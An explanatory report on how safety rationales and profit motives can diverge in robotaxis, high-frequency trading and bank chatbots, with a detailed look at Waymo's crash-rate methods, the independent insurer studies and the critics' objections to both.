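# Safety claims and commercial motives in robotaxis, algorithmic trading and AI customer service

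## What does it mean for a safety reason and a profit motive to come apart?

Robotaxis, trading algorithms and customer service chatbots do work that people used to do, and other people's physical safety or money depends on it. The companies behind them tend to talk to the public about fewer crashes, steadier markets or quicker help, and to investors about revenue and savings. Both sets of claims can be true, since a driverless taxi may hit fewer pedestrians and also cost less to run. But benefiting the public and making money can require different decisions, and then it matters which aim the company acts on.

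The safety rationale is the public benefit a company gives as its reason for automating. The commercial driver is the revenue, cost saving or company valuation it expects from automation. The gap is the difference between what the company would do or report if it followed the safety rationale and what the commercial driver gives it an incentive to do or report. A gap can exist without anybody lying. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on launch dates may sincerely believe the company's crash figures but never ask for the extra figures that might delay a launch.

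"Safety" means something different in each industry. In driving it means avoiding injuries. In trading it means stable and fair markets. In customer service it means protection from fraud, error and losing access to help. These have no common scale, so a 10 per cent fall in injuries can't be directly compared with a 10 per cent fall in trading costs.

### Who deploys, who pays and who bears the harm

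A robotaxi is a taxi with an automated driving system, which does all the driving under set conditions with no human supervising from the seat. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) names Waymo, Zoox and Tesla as companies expanding their services in the United States. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, begins its description of itself with the 1.4 million people who die in traffic crashes worldwide each year, and adds, "The status quo is not acceptable." Safety is the leading reason it gives, but it also promises freedom of movement and cleaner transport. Riders pay the fares, in some cities through Uber's app. Harm can fall on those riders, but also on people who never ordered a car, such as a cyclist in the next lane or a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind a stalled robotaxi.

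In trading, the deployers are mostly principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. Some do high-frequency trading, which profits from reacting within millionths or thousandths of a second. Their trade association, the Principal Traders Group of the futures industry body FIA, says the benefit they provide is liquidity, the ease of buying or selling an asset quickly without moving its price much. FIA PTG's *Welcome to the FIA Principal Traders Group blog* (2014) explains that buyers and sellers seldom arrive at exactly the same moment, so a trading firm buys when the seller is ready and sells when the buyer is. If the firm buys a share for $19.99 and sells it a second later for $20.01, it earns the two-cent difference, called the spread. Investors pay the spread through the share price, with no separate charge. The trade outlet Markets Media credits such firms with keeping spreads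 narrow.

Investors can also lose to these firms through latency arbitrage, in which a firm reaches an exchange first and trades against prices that others have not yet updated. Anyone with savings in a market could lose money if automated traders malfunction or all withdraw at once. The consultancy Greenwich thinks the firms improve liquidity on the whole, but concedes in a blog post that some in the market believe the opposite.

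Customer service automation is the most widespread of the three. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for household finance, found that all ten of the country's largest commercial banks used chatbots. Its report, *Chatbots in consumer finance*, lists advantages that may explain this, chiefly round-the-clock availability and immediate answers. According to the report, banks also adopted chatbots largely to cut the cost of human agents, at a reported saving of about 70 cents per interaction. The bank keeps that saving, at least at first, and customers with easy questions also benefit. Customers with unusual problems are worse off. They may have to find the exact words that the software recognises as a dispute, or get stuck in what the CFPB calls "doom loops" while a late fee falls due. Many bank chatbots in 2023 still followed simple rules, and today's language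 models can handle far more, but the incentive to replace staff has also grown as the software has improved.

### Private and public benefit

Economists have studied this kind of divergence for a century. In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, Pigou observed that industrialists are generally interested only in the private product of their operations, which is what they receive, and not in the social product, which is what everybody receives. The two differ when a paid service also helps or harms people outside the transaction who cannot be charged for the help or compensated for the harm. This side effect is called an externality, and the price of the service leaves it out. In a robotaxi ride, the company and the passenger are the parties to the transaction, and a cyclist on the road is outside it.

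Suppose a robotaxi company could spend $2 million on better detection of cyclists at night. The improvement would prevent $5 million of harm, for which the company would otherwise pay $1 million in compensation. The public as a whole, including the company, would gain $3 million, but the company itself would lose $1 million. A company that follows the profit motive would therefore leave the cars as they are, even if nobody there wishes cyclists any harm. Liability law narrows this gap when it makes the company pay for more of the harm.

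Externalities can also be positive. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, points out that when outsiders gain from a product without paying for it, markets supply too little of it. If robotaxis hit fewer cyclists than the human drivers they replace, cyclists benefit without paying a fare, and companies guided by profit alone will deploy the cars more slowly than would be best for the public. So a gap between private and public benefit does not by itself mean that a company is moving too fast.

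The idea fits driving best. In trading, part of the harm is a transfer from slow traders to fast ones, and only the instability reaches people who were not trading. In customer service, the injured party is usually the bank's own customer, who could in principle punish bad service by moving the account elsewhere. But the CFPB says people cannot see how poor the support is when they open an account. They find out when something goes wrong, and by then they have a frozen account or a disputed charge to deal with. The problem is hidden quality more than an externality, though it affects the bank's incentives similarly.

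### Four kinds of gap

The simplest gap between a safety reason and a profit motive is a false claim. Suppose a bank announces that its chatbot solves 80 per cent of customers' problems. Outside researchers call the same customers and find that the true figure is 50 per cent, because the bank had counted everyone who closed the chat window as satisfied. The higher number was better for business and nobody at the bank had a commercial reason to question it, so the remedy is to have someone else do the count again.

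A company's claim can also be true by the measure it chose and false by others. For example, a trading firm might say it has made trading cheaper and correctly show that the spread on orders of 100 shares has halved. Over the same period, a pension fund selling half a million shares might find that the price drops faster as it sells, making the trade more expensive than before. Rechecking the firm's figure would only confirm it, so testing the claim requires measuring the cost of large orders too.

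Yarin and Anand (2026) make this objection to robotaxis in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*. Both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft. They accept that driverless cars crash less than people do, but argue that drivers also did things that crash rates don't measure, such as noticing that a passenger had passed out or moving the car out of an ambulance's way. They grant that removing the driver also removes some dangers, and that many women feel safer without a stranger at the wheel. Their examples show that removing the driver can cause harms other than crashes, but it is harder to say how common these harms are because, as they also complain, the industry has no agreed way of naming and counting them.

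A safety claim can also be true of a company's current operations but not of the places or uses it is adding. For example, a robotaxi fleet might have an excellent three-year record in a dry, flat city with wide streets. The company might then cite that record when it applies to open in a mountain town where the roads are icy from November to March. The numbers in the application would all be correct, but none would come from driving on ice.

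Waymo words its safety claim with some care. It says its cars make roads safer "in the places where we currently operate", and it compares them with human drivers on surface streets, which leaves out freeways. But those places change as the company expands. Its September 2026 safety analysis covered five metropolitan areas, and in July it had said it would soon start driving without a human at the wheel in four others, including Denver. The older results are some evidence about Denver, because the cars share software and sensors, but they are weaker evidence about driving there in a snowstorm. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) raises a related doubt about unusual events in any city: a car that is safer than a human on an average road under normal conditions may not be safer when things get unruly.

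The last kind of gap is the hardest to see because the safety claim is true. Suppose a robotaxi company has promised investors that it will launch in six new cities by December, and in March it fixes the launch date. In November its safety team finishes a study of the six cities with good results, and the cars launch on time. The residents are as safe as the company says, but only by luck, because the company would have launched whatever the study found. If the next study has bad results, the company will still launch on schedule. Crash data can't reveal this gap, since the data are good, so it can only be found by looking at how the company makes decisions.

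### Why motive alone settles nothing

A safety claim can be true even if the company profits when people believe it. Dismissing the claim for that reason alone is a circumstantial ad hominem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates this with factory owners whose own studies find their pollution within legal limits. Critics may reject the studies as self-serving, but the studies may be sound.

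Still, it makes sense to consider who is making a safety claim. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, a paper on the theory of argument, distinguishes an argument from a statement made on someone's say-so. If a robotaxi company publishes its mileage, its crashes and its method of comparison, it has made an argument, and pointing to its share price does not answer that argument. If a bank merely says that its new assistant keeps customers safe, the listener has only the bank's word, and the bank's interest is a fair reason to give that word less weight. Most corporate claims fall between these two cases, because they include published totals but base them on internal records that outsiders cannot inspect.

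*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) pooled papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies reported favourable results for the product's effectiveness about 1.27 times as often. They were no worse on most of the standard checks for bias, and better on one, the blinding of participants and researchers to who gets which treatment. Yet their conclusions matched their own results less often, so a study can pass the usual checks and still favour its sponsor. If sponsored and independent studies tested equally good products, the same number of independent studies would have produced about 100 favourable results for every 127 in the sponsored ones. That modest difference justifies a discount, the amount by which a reader reduces a claimed benefit because of who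 makes the claim and how well outsiders can check it, but falls far short of justifying disbelief. The right discount for a robotaxi fleet could be larger or smaller, since drug trials differ from crash statistics.

Opponents of automation deserve the same treatment, because they have money at stake too. In his classic 1983 account, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle noted that American laws closing bars on Sundays were supported both by Baptists, who objected to drink, and by bootleggers, who sold it illegally and did better with the bars shut. He also wrote that industry and labour look to regulators for protection from competition and technological change. A taxi company that wants robotaxis banned will talk about the danger to pedestrians rather than its lost fares, though it may be right about the danger.

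### The test of diverging decisions

Motives are hard to see and prove little, so it is better to look at what a company does when safety and revenue favor different decisions. Most of what companies do is no help here, because safety and revenue favor the same decision. For example, a robotaxi company that cared only about safety and one that cared only about revenue would both open in a sunny suburb with a good safety record.

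A decision is evidence of a company's motive to the extent that a company governed by safety and one governed by revenue would make it differently. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that either motive governs a robotaxi company. If both sorts of company would open in a given suburb nine times in ten, the odds stay at one to one after it opens there. But suppose engineers find a software fault just before a lucrative holiday weekend. A company governed by safety might ground its cars eight times in ten, and a company governed by revenue two times in ten. The odds would then move to four to one in favour of safety if the company grounds its cars, and four to one against if it doesn't. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any others.

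Each industry has decisions of this kind. A robotaxi operator must decide whether to suspend service in thick fog on a busy night. A trading firm must decide whether to keep offering to buy while prices are collapsing. Markets Media describes providing liquidity "in all market conditions" as the hallmark of liquidity providers. In calm conditions this costs them little, since it is how they earn the spread. In a crash, the firm has most to lose by buying when investors most need a buyer. A bank must decide how many steps to put between a customer and a human agent. The CFPB also raises the questions of whether automated systems will waive a fee as readily as a person would, and whether the bank spends its development budget on helping customers or on promoting products to them.

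The test has to count long-term revenue as well as short-term revenue. Grounding a fleet for a weekend loses fares, but a company could lose its operating permit after a serious crash, so one that thought only about money might still ground the cars. Once an observer subtracts the losses a decision avoided from what it cost, fewer decisions look like real conflicts between safety and profit. If a company grounds its cars only to keep its permit, the public is still protected as long as the threat to the permit is credible. Outsiders also see some decisions much better than others. A company announces a launch in a new city but seldom discloses that it postponed one because the cars were not ready.

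## Are robotaxis as safe as their operators say?

Outsiders can see a robotaxi company's crashes more easily than its decisions. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has used its Standing General Order to make companies report crashes involving automated driving. A crash count means little by itself, since a fleet that drives twice as far will crash about twice as often. To judge a fleet, a researcher also needs its driverless miles (those driven with no human at the wheel) and a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers in the same places, adjusted to make the comparison fair. Companies don't have to publish their driverless miles, but Waymo does, so most of the evidence is about Waymo.

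### How Waymo gets its figures

Waymo starts from the crash reports it files under the federal order. It counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone involved, inside or outside the robotaxi, reported even a minor injury, regardless of fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the robotaxi or the robotaxi was in a proper parking space, because police records don't count human-driven vehicles in those situations either. It then divides the remaining crashes by driverless miles to get the robotaxi crash rate.

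To build its human benchmark, Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human fleet, while a collision between a robotaxi and a human driver involves only one of Waymo's. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower number would overstate the robotaxis' relative risk by about 70 per cent.

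Waymo then raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. If so, the police record only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, and dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68 raises it by 47 per cent. Waymo doesn't adjust its own rate because, it says, its sensors detect collisions and federal rules require it to report them. It concedes that the 32 per cent, a national estimate, may not fit each city.

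The last adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do half their driving in each, so their average is four. If robotaxis do three-quarters of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2, or five. Waymo weights its benchmark this way. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) reproduces company research in which human drivers on surface streets in Memphis had fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. Feng Guo, a Virginia Tech statistician quoted in Autonomous Vehicle International, says a good benchmark must also match the type of road and the time of day. Waymo can't yet adjust for time of day, because its traffic data are annual averages. Human drivers crash more often late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than humans do, the benchmark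 is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it looks.

Over 170.7 million driverless miles to December 2025, Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 121 in all. At the benchmark rate of 3.90, human drivers would have had about 666 over the same distance. Waymo gives the difference as 544 crashes, which is the headline reduction of 82 per cent (1 − 0.71/3.90). Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall to about 2.65 and the reduction to 73 per cent, so the correction accounts for only nine of the 82 points.

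The newest release, from September 2026, covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June. Waymo puts its injury rate at 0.67, still 82 per cent below the benchmark of 3.77. Its rate is also 82 per cent lower for crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 95 per cent lower for crashes that cause serious injury or death.

Headlines such as Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) lead with the 95 per cent figure, but it is based on the fewest crashes. By Waymo's numbers, there were about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only once it has obtained the police report, and lists the case as unknown until then. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would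 drop to 90 per cent, which would still be impressive. The 95 per cent figure is therefore less settled than the injury figure.

The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a separate comparison, so the 82 per cent reduction doesn't measure the safety of its freeway driving. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that California's regulator halted that driving in November 2026 after several cars entered a construction closure. Waymo doesn't state whether its mileage total also excludes freeways. If the total includes them, the injury rate is slightly too low, because the benchmark leaves them out. The error is probably small. Even if a tenth of the miles were on freeways and produced no injuries, removing them would raise the rate only to 0.74, and the reduction would be 80 per cent.

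### The insurers' study

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026) compared Waymo with human drivers after removing minor crashes from Waymo's count. Waymo's own comparison instead adds estimated unreported crashes to the human count.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering every company with highly automated cars. Companies often file several reports on one crash, and General Motors filed its own report on each crash of its subsidiary Cruise, so removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers discarded another 239 because the car was not on a public road, a human was driving, or the event was not what most people would call a crash, such as a parking gate arm coming down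 on the car. Two more reports were too incomplete to use, which left 736 crashes.

For each of these crashes, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the robotaxi's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on an answer, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups so as not to favor the robotaxis. Waymo cars were involved in 89 of the 159 crashes, 64 of them with no human driver in the car.

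Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles by then, with 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 per cent. For injury crashes, Waymo's rate was 0.28 and the human rate was 1.49, a reduction of 81 per cent. The results for individual cities varied much more and did not match Waymo's own results well.

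| City | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles, to June 2026 (robotaxi / human) | Teoh and colleagues: all police-reportable crashes per million miles, 2021–2024 (robotaxi / human) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 (71% lower) | 1.10 / 4.63 (76% lower) |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 (90% lower) | 1.56 / 2.40 (35% lower) |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 (65% lower) | 1.16 / 4.01 (71% lower) |
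| Austin | 0.52 / 3.25 (84% lower) | 3.60 / 3.48 (4% higher) |

The small sample explains the Austin result. Waymo had driven only 555,000 driverless miles there and had two crashes. One fewer crash would have put its rate 48 per cent below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55 per cent above.

In San Francisco, the disagreement is mostly about the human drivers. The city's drivers have the highest injury rate of the four cities in Waymo's data, but the lowest overall crash rate in the institute's. Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the parts of the city where its cars go. Teoh and colleagues compared them with drivers in the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places across the bay, although Waymo's cars kept roughly to San Francisco itself. Dense city streets produce more crashes per mile, so the 35 per cent is probably too low. But the 90 per cent isn't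 necessarily right either, because it also depends on the correction for unreported crashes and on how well Waymo's location weighting works.

The overall reduction of 68 per cent is smaller than Waymo's 82 per cent because it includes crashes that hurt nobody. Such crashes made up 43 of the 64, and Waymo's rate for them was only 63 per cent lower than the human rate. A robotaxi can avoid hitting things more easily than it can avoid being hit by other drivers. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars struck the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but other drivers struck them from behind only 40 per cent less often. Many of those collisions damage a car without injuring anyone.

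The two methods find almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 81 and 82 per cent. This is partly luck, because two large differences between them nearly cancel. The institute's injury rate for Waymo is about 2.5 times lower than Waymo's own figure to December 2025, because it leaves out people who complained of pain and then walked away. Its injury rate for human drivers is about 2.6 times lower than Waymo's equivalent, mainly because it adds nothing for unreported crashes and doesn't weight by location. With only 14 Waymo injury crashes, the margin of error runs from 68 to 89 per cent. Another seven crashes had injuries of unknown severity or none, and if all seven caused injuries, the reduction would be about 72 per cent. The agreement is good evidence that the reduction is large, but weaker evidence of its exact size.

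The weakest part of the method is the judgement about which crashes a reasonable person would report. To check it, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement in the federal data. They found it in 68 per cent of the "yes" crashes, 42 per cent of the "maybe" crashes and 16 per cent of the rest, and concluded that their count was if anything too high. But they left the rest out of the count, and that group was so large that 16 per cent of it is many crashes. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police had some involvement in about 83 crashes, not 64, and the overall reduction would be nearer 59 per cent. This is only a rough check, because officers sometimes attend a crash without filing a report.

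The study is also less independent than it first appears. Insurers would pay out less if crashes fell, but they could lose premiums if fewer people owned cars, so it is hard to say which result would suit them. The study depends more directly on Waymo, which supplied the mileage because nobody else has it, and two of the researchers had written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. Still, the researchers chose their own method, published unflattering city results and complained about the federal data. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but said the present system could not keep track of a large expansion.

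### Insurance claims and empty cars

Insurance claims can capture crashes that police reports miss, because people seeking compensation have a reason to come forward. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, led a 2024 study by Di Lillo, Gode, Zhou and colleagues called *Comparative safety performance of autonomous- and human drivers*. Waymo reports that over 3.8 million miles, its cars had 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. A follow-up covering 25.3 million miles found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims. Compared with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which are safer than the average car on the road, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. This is some evidence that Waymo's results are not due only to its cars being new.

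Waymo staff co-wrote both studies, including Trent Victor, the company's director of safety research. This is a reason to discount the findings somewhat, though Swiss Re also needs to price this kind of risk correctly. The claims measure something slightly different from the crash rates, because people bring third-party liability claims against the party they hold responsible. The claims therefore reflect the harm that robotaxis cause more than the crashes they are involved in.

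None of these comparisons fully accounts for empty cars. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, while a robotaxi on its way to a pickup has none. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Of the 64 crashes in the institute's study, 31 involved an empty Waymo, and 25 of those caused only property damage. Of the 33 crashes with someone in the Waymo, 18 caused only property damage.

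Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated how much empty cars affect the comparison between robotaxis and human drivers. Jang took driverless crashes from all operators' federal reports, used a language model to sort the written accounts into crash types, and compared them with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Among crashes that met a minimum severity, someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless ones and 66 per cent of the human-driven ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Counting only robotaxis with passengers, the share with an injury rose to 44 per cent and the gap shrank to 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore explain about 42 per cent of the original gap.

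Jang's 42 per cent doesn't apply to Waymo's whole safety advantage, because it concerns only how often a crash hurts someone, while the 82 per cent also depends on how often crashes happen. Waymo's best reply is that crashes in which an airbag fires are also 82 per cent less common, and its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car. That figure also includes no correction for unreported human crashes, so two of the main doubts about the injury result don't apply to it. Teoh and colleagues add that an empty car is in one sense a real benefit, since a person who isn't in the car can't get hurt.

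Jang also found a problem with the federal reports, in which the companies describe their own crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the language model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven when it read the companies' accounts. For nearly 18 per cent of airbag crashes, the accounts had so little detail that the model judged the crashes too minor to report to the police. This is a concern for the institute's study, which relied on the same kind of text, although its researchers automatically included any crash with a recorded airbag deployment.

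Other results in Jang's paper are consistent with cautious driving. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, as did single-vehicle crashes. In the more serious rear-end collisions, the automated car hit the vehicle in front about one-eighth as often as it was hit from behind. Jang used the recorded points of contact to determine which vehicle hit the other, so the companies' wording could not bias this result.

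### What the critics dispute

For *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, written in January, six months before the institute's study, Zipper (2026) interviewed researchers outside the industry who found the safety claims unproven. Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that outsiders lacked the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. The institute's study now addresses part of Liu's complaint, but nobody has run the controlled experiments he also wants, which would compare robotaxis and human drivers in the same weather and road conditions.

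Liu also objects that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* raises the same point about easier driving conditions, and Waymo replies in the article that it uses benchmarks matched to its own driving. The match is incomplete, because excluding freeways still leaves other fast roads in the comparison. In the institute's data, which also exclude freeways, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 or below, against 8 per cent of the human crashes. This could bias the comparison in either direction, because crowded, slow streets produce more collisions per mile while fast roads produce worse ones.

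Gizmodo also cites research by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) in which automated vehicles had 5.25 times the accident risk of human drivers at dawn and dusk, and nearly twice the risk when turning. Waymo answered that its cars drive around the clock in all weather, which doesn't address how well they drive at dusk. A better answer is that the research, as Jang points out, mixed fully automated cars with cars that only assist a human driver, so it may reveal little about Waymo. But neither Waymo nor the institute has mileage by time of day, so they can't rule out a problem at dusk.

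Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a company can't call its car safe without disclosing how much "babysitting" it gets from remote staff. Waymo points to an audit by the German safety firm TÜV SÜD, which found that its remote assistance followed industry best practice. Cummings's objection does little to weaken the evidence from past crashes, because the crash rate already reflects whatever help the cars received. It matters more for emergencies that affect many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and Cummings suspected that the remote operation had played a part.

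Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, objects to adding up miles from different versions of the software. One bad update could make a safe car dangerous overnight, so he wants companies to "reset the odometer" after each major change. Waymo says that it tests every major update thoroughly, and that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Its two latest data releases allow a rough version of Koopman's test. Between December 2025 and June 2026, Waymo's total grew by about 100 million miles, including all of Atlanta's, and about 60 injury crashes. That rate, 0.6 per million miles, is about 83 per cent below the benchmark, so the good average doesn't come only from older software. The next update could still make the cars less safe. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars were driving past stopped school buses, and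 Cummings thought that an update might have caused the problem.

Even an accurate comparison with the average human driver sets a fairly low bar. That average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues write that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo says it is measuring its effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover, so a crash rate for them is hard to calculate. Both positions are reasonable. A city deciding whether robotaxis will reduce injuries should use the average driver. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful, sober friend would need a comparison with careful, sober drivers, which nobody has produced.

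Robotaxis could also add traffic. If nearly half of their miles are empty, carrying a passenger one mile takes about two miles of driving. At Waymo's rates, this would cause about 1.3 injury crashes for every million miles with a passenger, against 3.8 for someone driving their own car, so the reduction falls from 82 to about 64 per cent. Human taxi and ride-hailing drivers also cruise without passengers, so the comparison with them is more favorable to robotaxis. Koopman is right that harm per person matters in the end, not harm per mile, but at Waymo's crash rates, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes rose overall.

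### The record on deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to show whether its cars prevent them. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without killing anyone to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

Suppose the fleet is exactly as deadly as human drivers, who at the time caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Over n miles it would cause r × n deaths on average, where r is the death rate per mile. When events are rare and independent, the chance of seeing none at all is e^(−rn). To be 95 per cent confident that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, that chance must fall to 5 per cent:

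e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come very close to this number, but they include fatal crashes. Zipper counted two in the first 127 million miles and wrote that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Each death raises the distance required, and with two deaths the same calculation gives about 580 million miles.

Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, went further and divided miles by deaths. Two deaths in 127 million miles is one every 64 million, while American drivers average about 80 million miles per death, so Waymo looks worse. But the two figures count different things. Waymo's includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, while the national figure counts each death once, however many cars were involved. The institute's data allow a fairer comparison. In the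 four urban areas, human drivers had 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways, counting a crash once for each driver involved, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 127 million miles would produce 2.8 fatal crashes, and Waymo had two.

Waymo's newest data doesn't list deaths separately, but it includes about three serious or fatal crashes to June 2026, so at most about three were fatal, unless police reports are still missing. Two or three fatal crashes would look encouraging compared with about six at the human rate, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time by chance. Victor accepts that there isn't enough mileage for conclusions about deaths alone. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take about two billion miles.

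The evidence that Waymo saves lives is still indirect. Serious injuries have fallen sharply, and the causes of many deaths, such as drink and speeding, mostly don't apply to its cars. Waymo also rebuilt fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each human driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced a driver who was responding to someone else. Waymo ran those simulations itself, so they deserve less weight than its road record. Waymo's cars probably cause fewer deaths than human drivers on the streets where they operate, but the death count doesn't yet prove it.

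### Tesla, Zoox and the missing miles

None of this evidence applies to other companies. They use different sensors and software, and they are legally required to report crashes but not miles driven. When Zipper asked about Tesla and Zoox, a spokesman for the insurers' institute said there was too little data on either "to draw any conclusions". Both companies had small fleets in few cities, and neither answered Zipper's questions.

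The institute found ten Zoox crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. That would be about the human rate if the fleet had driven 2.5 million miles, and about 75 per cent below it if the fleet had driven 10 million. Without the mileage, readers can't tell whether Zoox's fleet is as dangerous as human drivers or as safe as Waymo's. Some of the crashes may also have happened with a human supervisor on board, so a useful mileage figure would have to separate supervised miles from driverless ones.

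Jang's method doesn't need mileage data, so it can include every company. With the dominant operator excluded, the remaining automated cars still struck the car in front only about one-seventh as often as other cars struck them from behind. The sample was so small that the true ratio could be anywhere from zero to nearly one-half. Even an exact ratio would not show whether robotaxis are as safe as their operators say, because a fleet could cause very few rear-end crashes and still have every other kind of crash twice as often as human drivers.

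Cruise took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023, after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. The institute had no comparable mileage for Cruise, so it could not tell whether the company's cars had been crashing more often than human drivers before then. It counted 41 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars, nearly all in 2023, and 64 involving Waymo's over the whole study period. The researchers thought the Cruise car was possibly or probably the main cause in 22 per cent of its crashes, against 16 per cent for Waymo.

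## What sets the pace of robotaxi deployment, safety evidence or revenue?

Either safety evidence or revenue could explain Waymo's expansion on surface streets, because its cars have a good safety record there and more cars would bring in more money. Its freeway service is a better test, because Waymo had strong commercial reasons to offer it and its published crash comparison excludes freeways.

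### What a company gains by growing

The business depends on removing the driver. If a driver's time costs $20 an hour and a car works 15 hours a day, 350 days a year, driving that car costs $105,000 a year in labor. A robotaxi company saves that money but has to supply the car, which ride-hailing drivers usually provide themselves. In 2021 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that a fully equipped Waymo cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which meant a price somewhat over $100,000. At $150,000 spread over five years, the car would cost $30,000 a year before electricity, repairs and insurance. Tesla is aiming for a much lower price. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised in 2024 that its two-seat Cybercab would sell for less than $30,000.

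The saving also depends on how many people help the cars remotely. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 support workers for every car, which would use up the whole saving. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at a time for about 3,000 cars. At $20 an hour each, those agents would cost less than 50 cents per car per hour, not counting the people who clean, charge and retrieve the cars. Most of the remaining costs are the same whether a car is busy or parked, so every hour off the road is expensive.

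Waymo has attracted riders without offering low prices. Its rides in San Francisco cost an average of $20.43 in spring 2025, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft, according to the price comparison app Obi. In January 2026 Waymo was selling more than 450,000 rides a week, which at $20 each would bring in about $470 million a year. Alphabet does not publish Waymo's profit or loss. It includes Waymo in its Other Bets segment, which lost $4.4 billion in 2024 on revenue of $1.6 billion.

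Yet in February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion from investors at a valuation of $126 billion, roughly 270 times that estimate of its yearly fares. At that price, investors are paying mostly for rides Waymo doesn't sell yet, in cities and on roads it hasn't reached. So the prospect of a much larger service is a stronger commercial motive than current fares.

Waymo presents safety and growth together in its public statements. At the end of 2025, Waymo (2025) announced early work on more than 20 additional cities, including Tokyo and London, under a heading about building "Thoughtfully and at Scale". A month later, in *Advice Letter 0004* (Waymo, 2026), it asked a California regulator to approve its updated passenger safety plan so that it could carry passengers in more of the state, including Sacramento and San Diego. Waymo wrote in the letter that safety was "at the core" of its mission.

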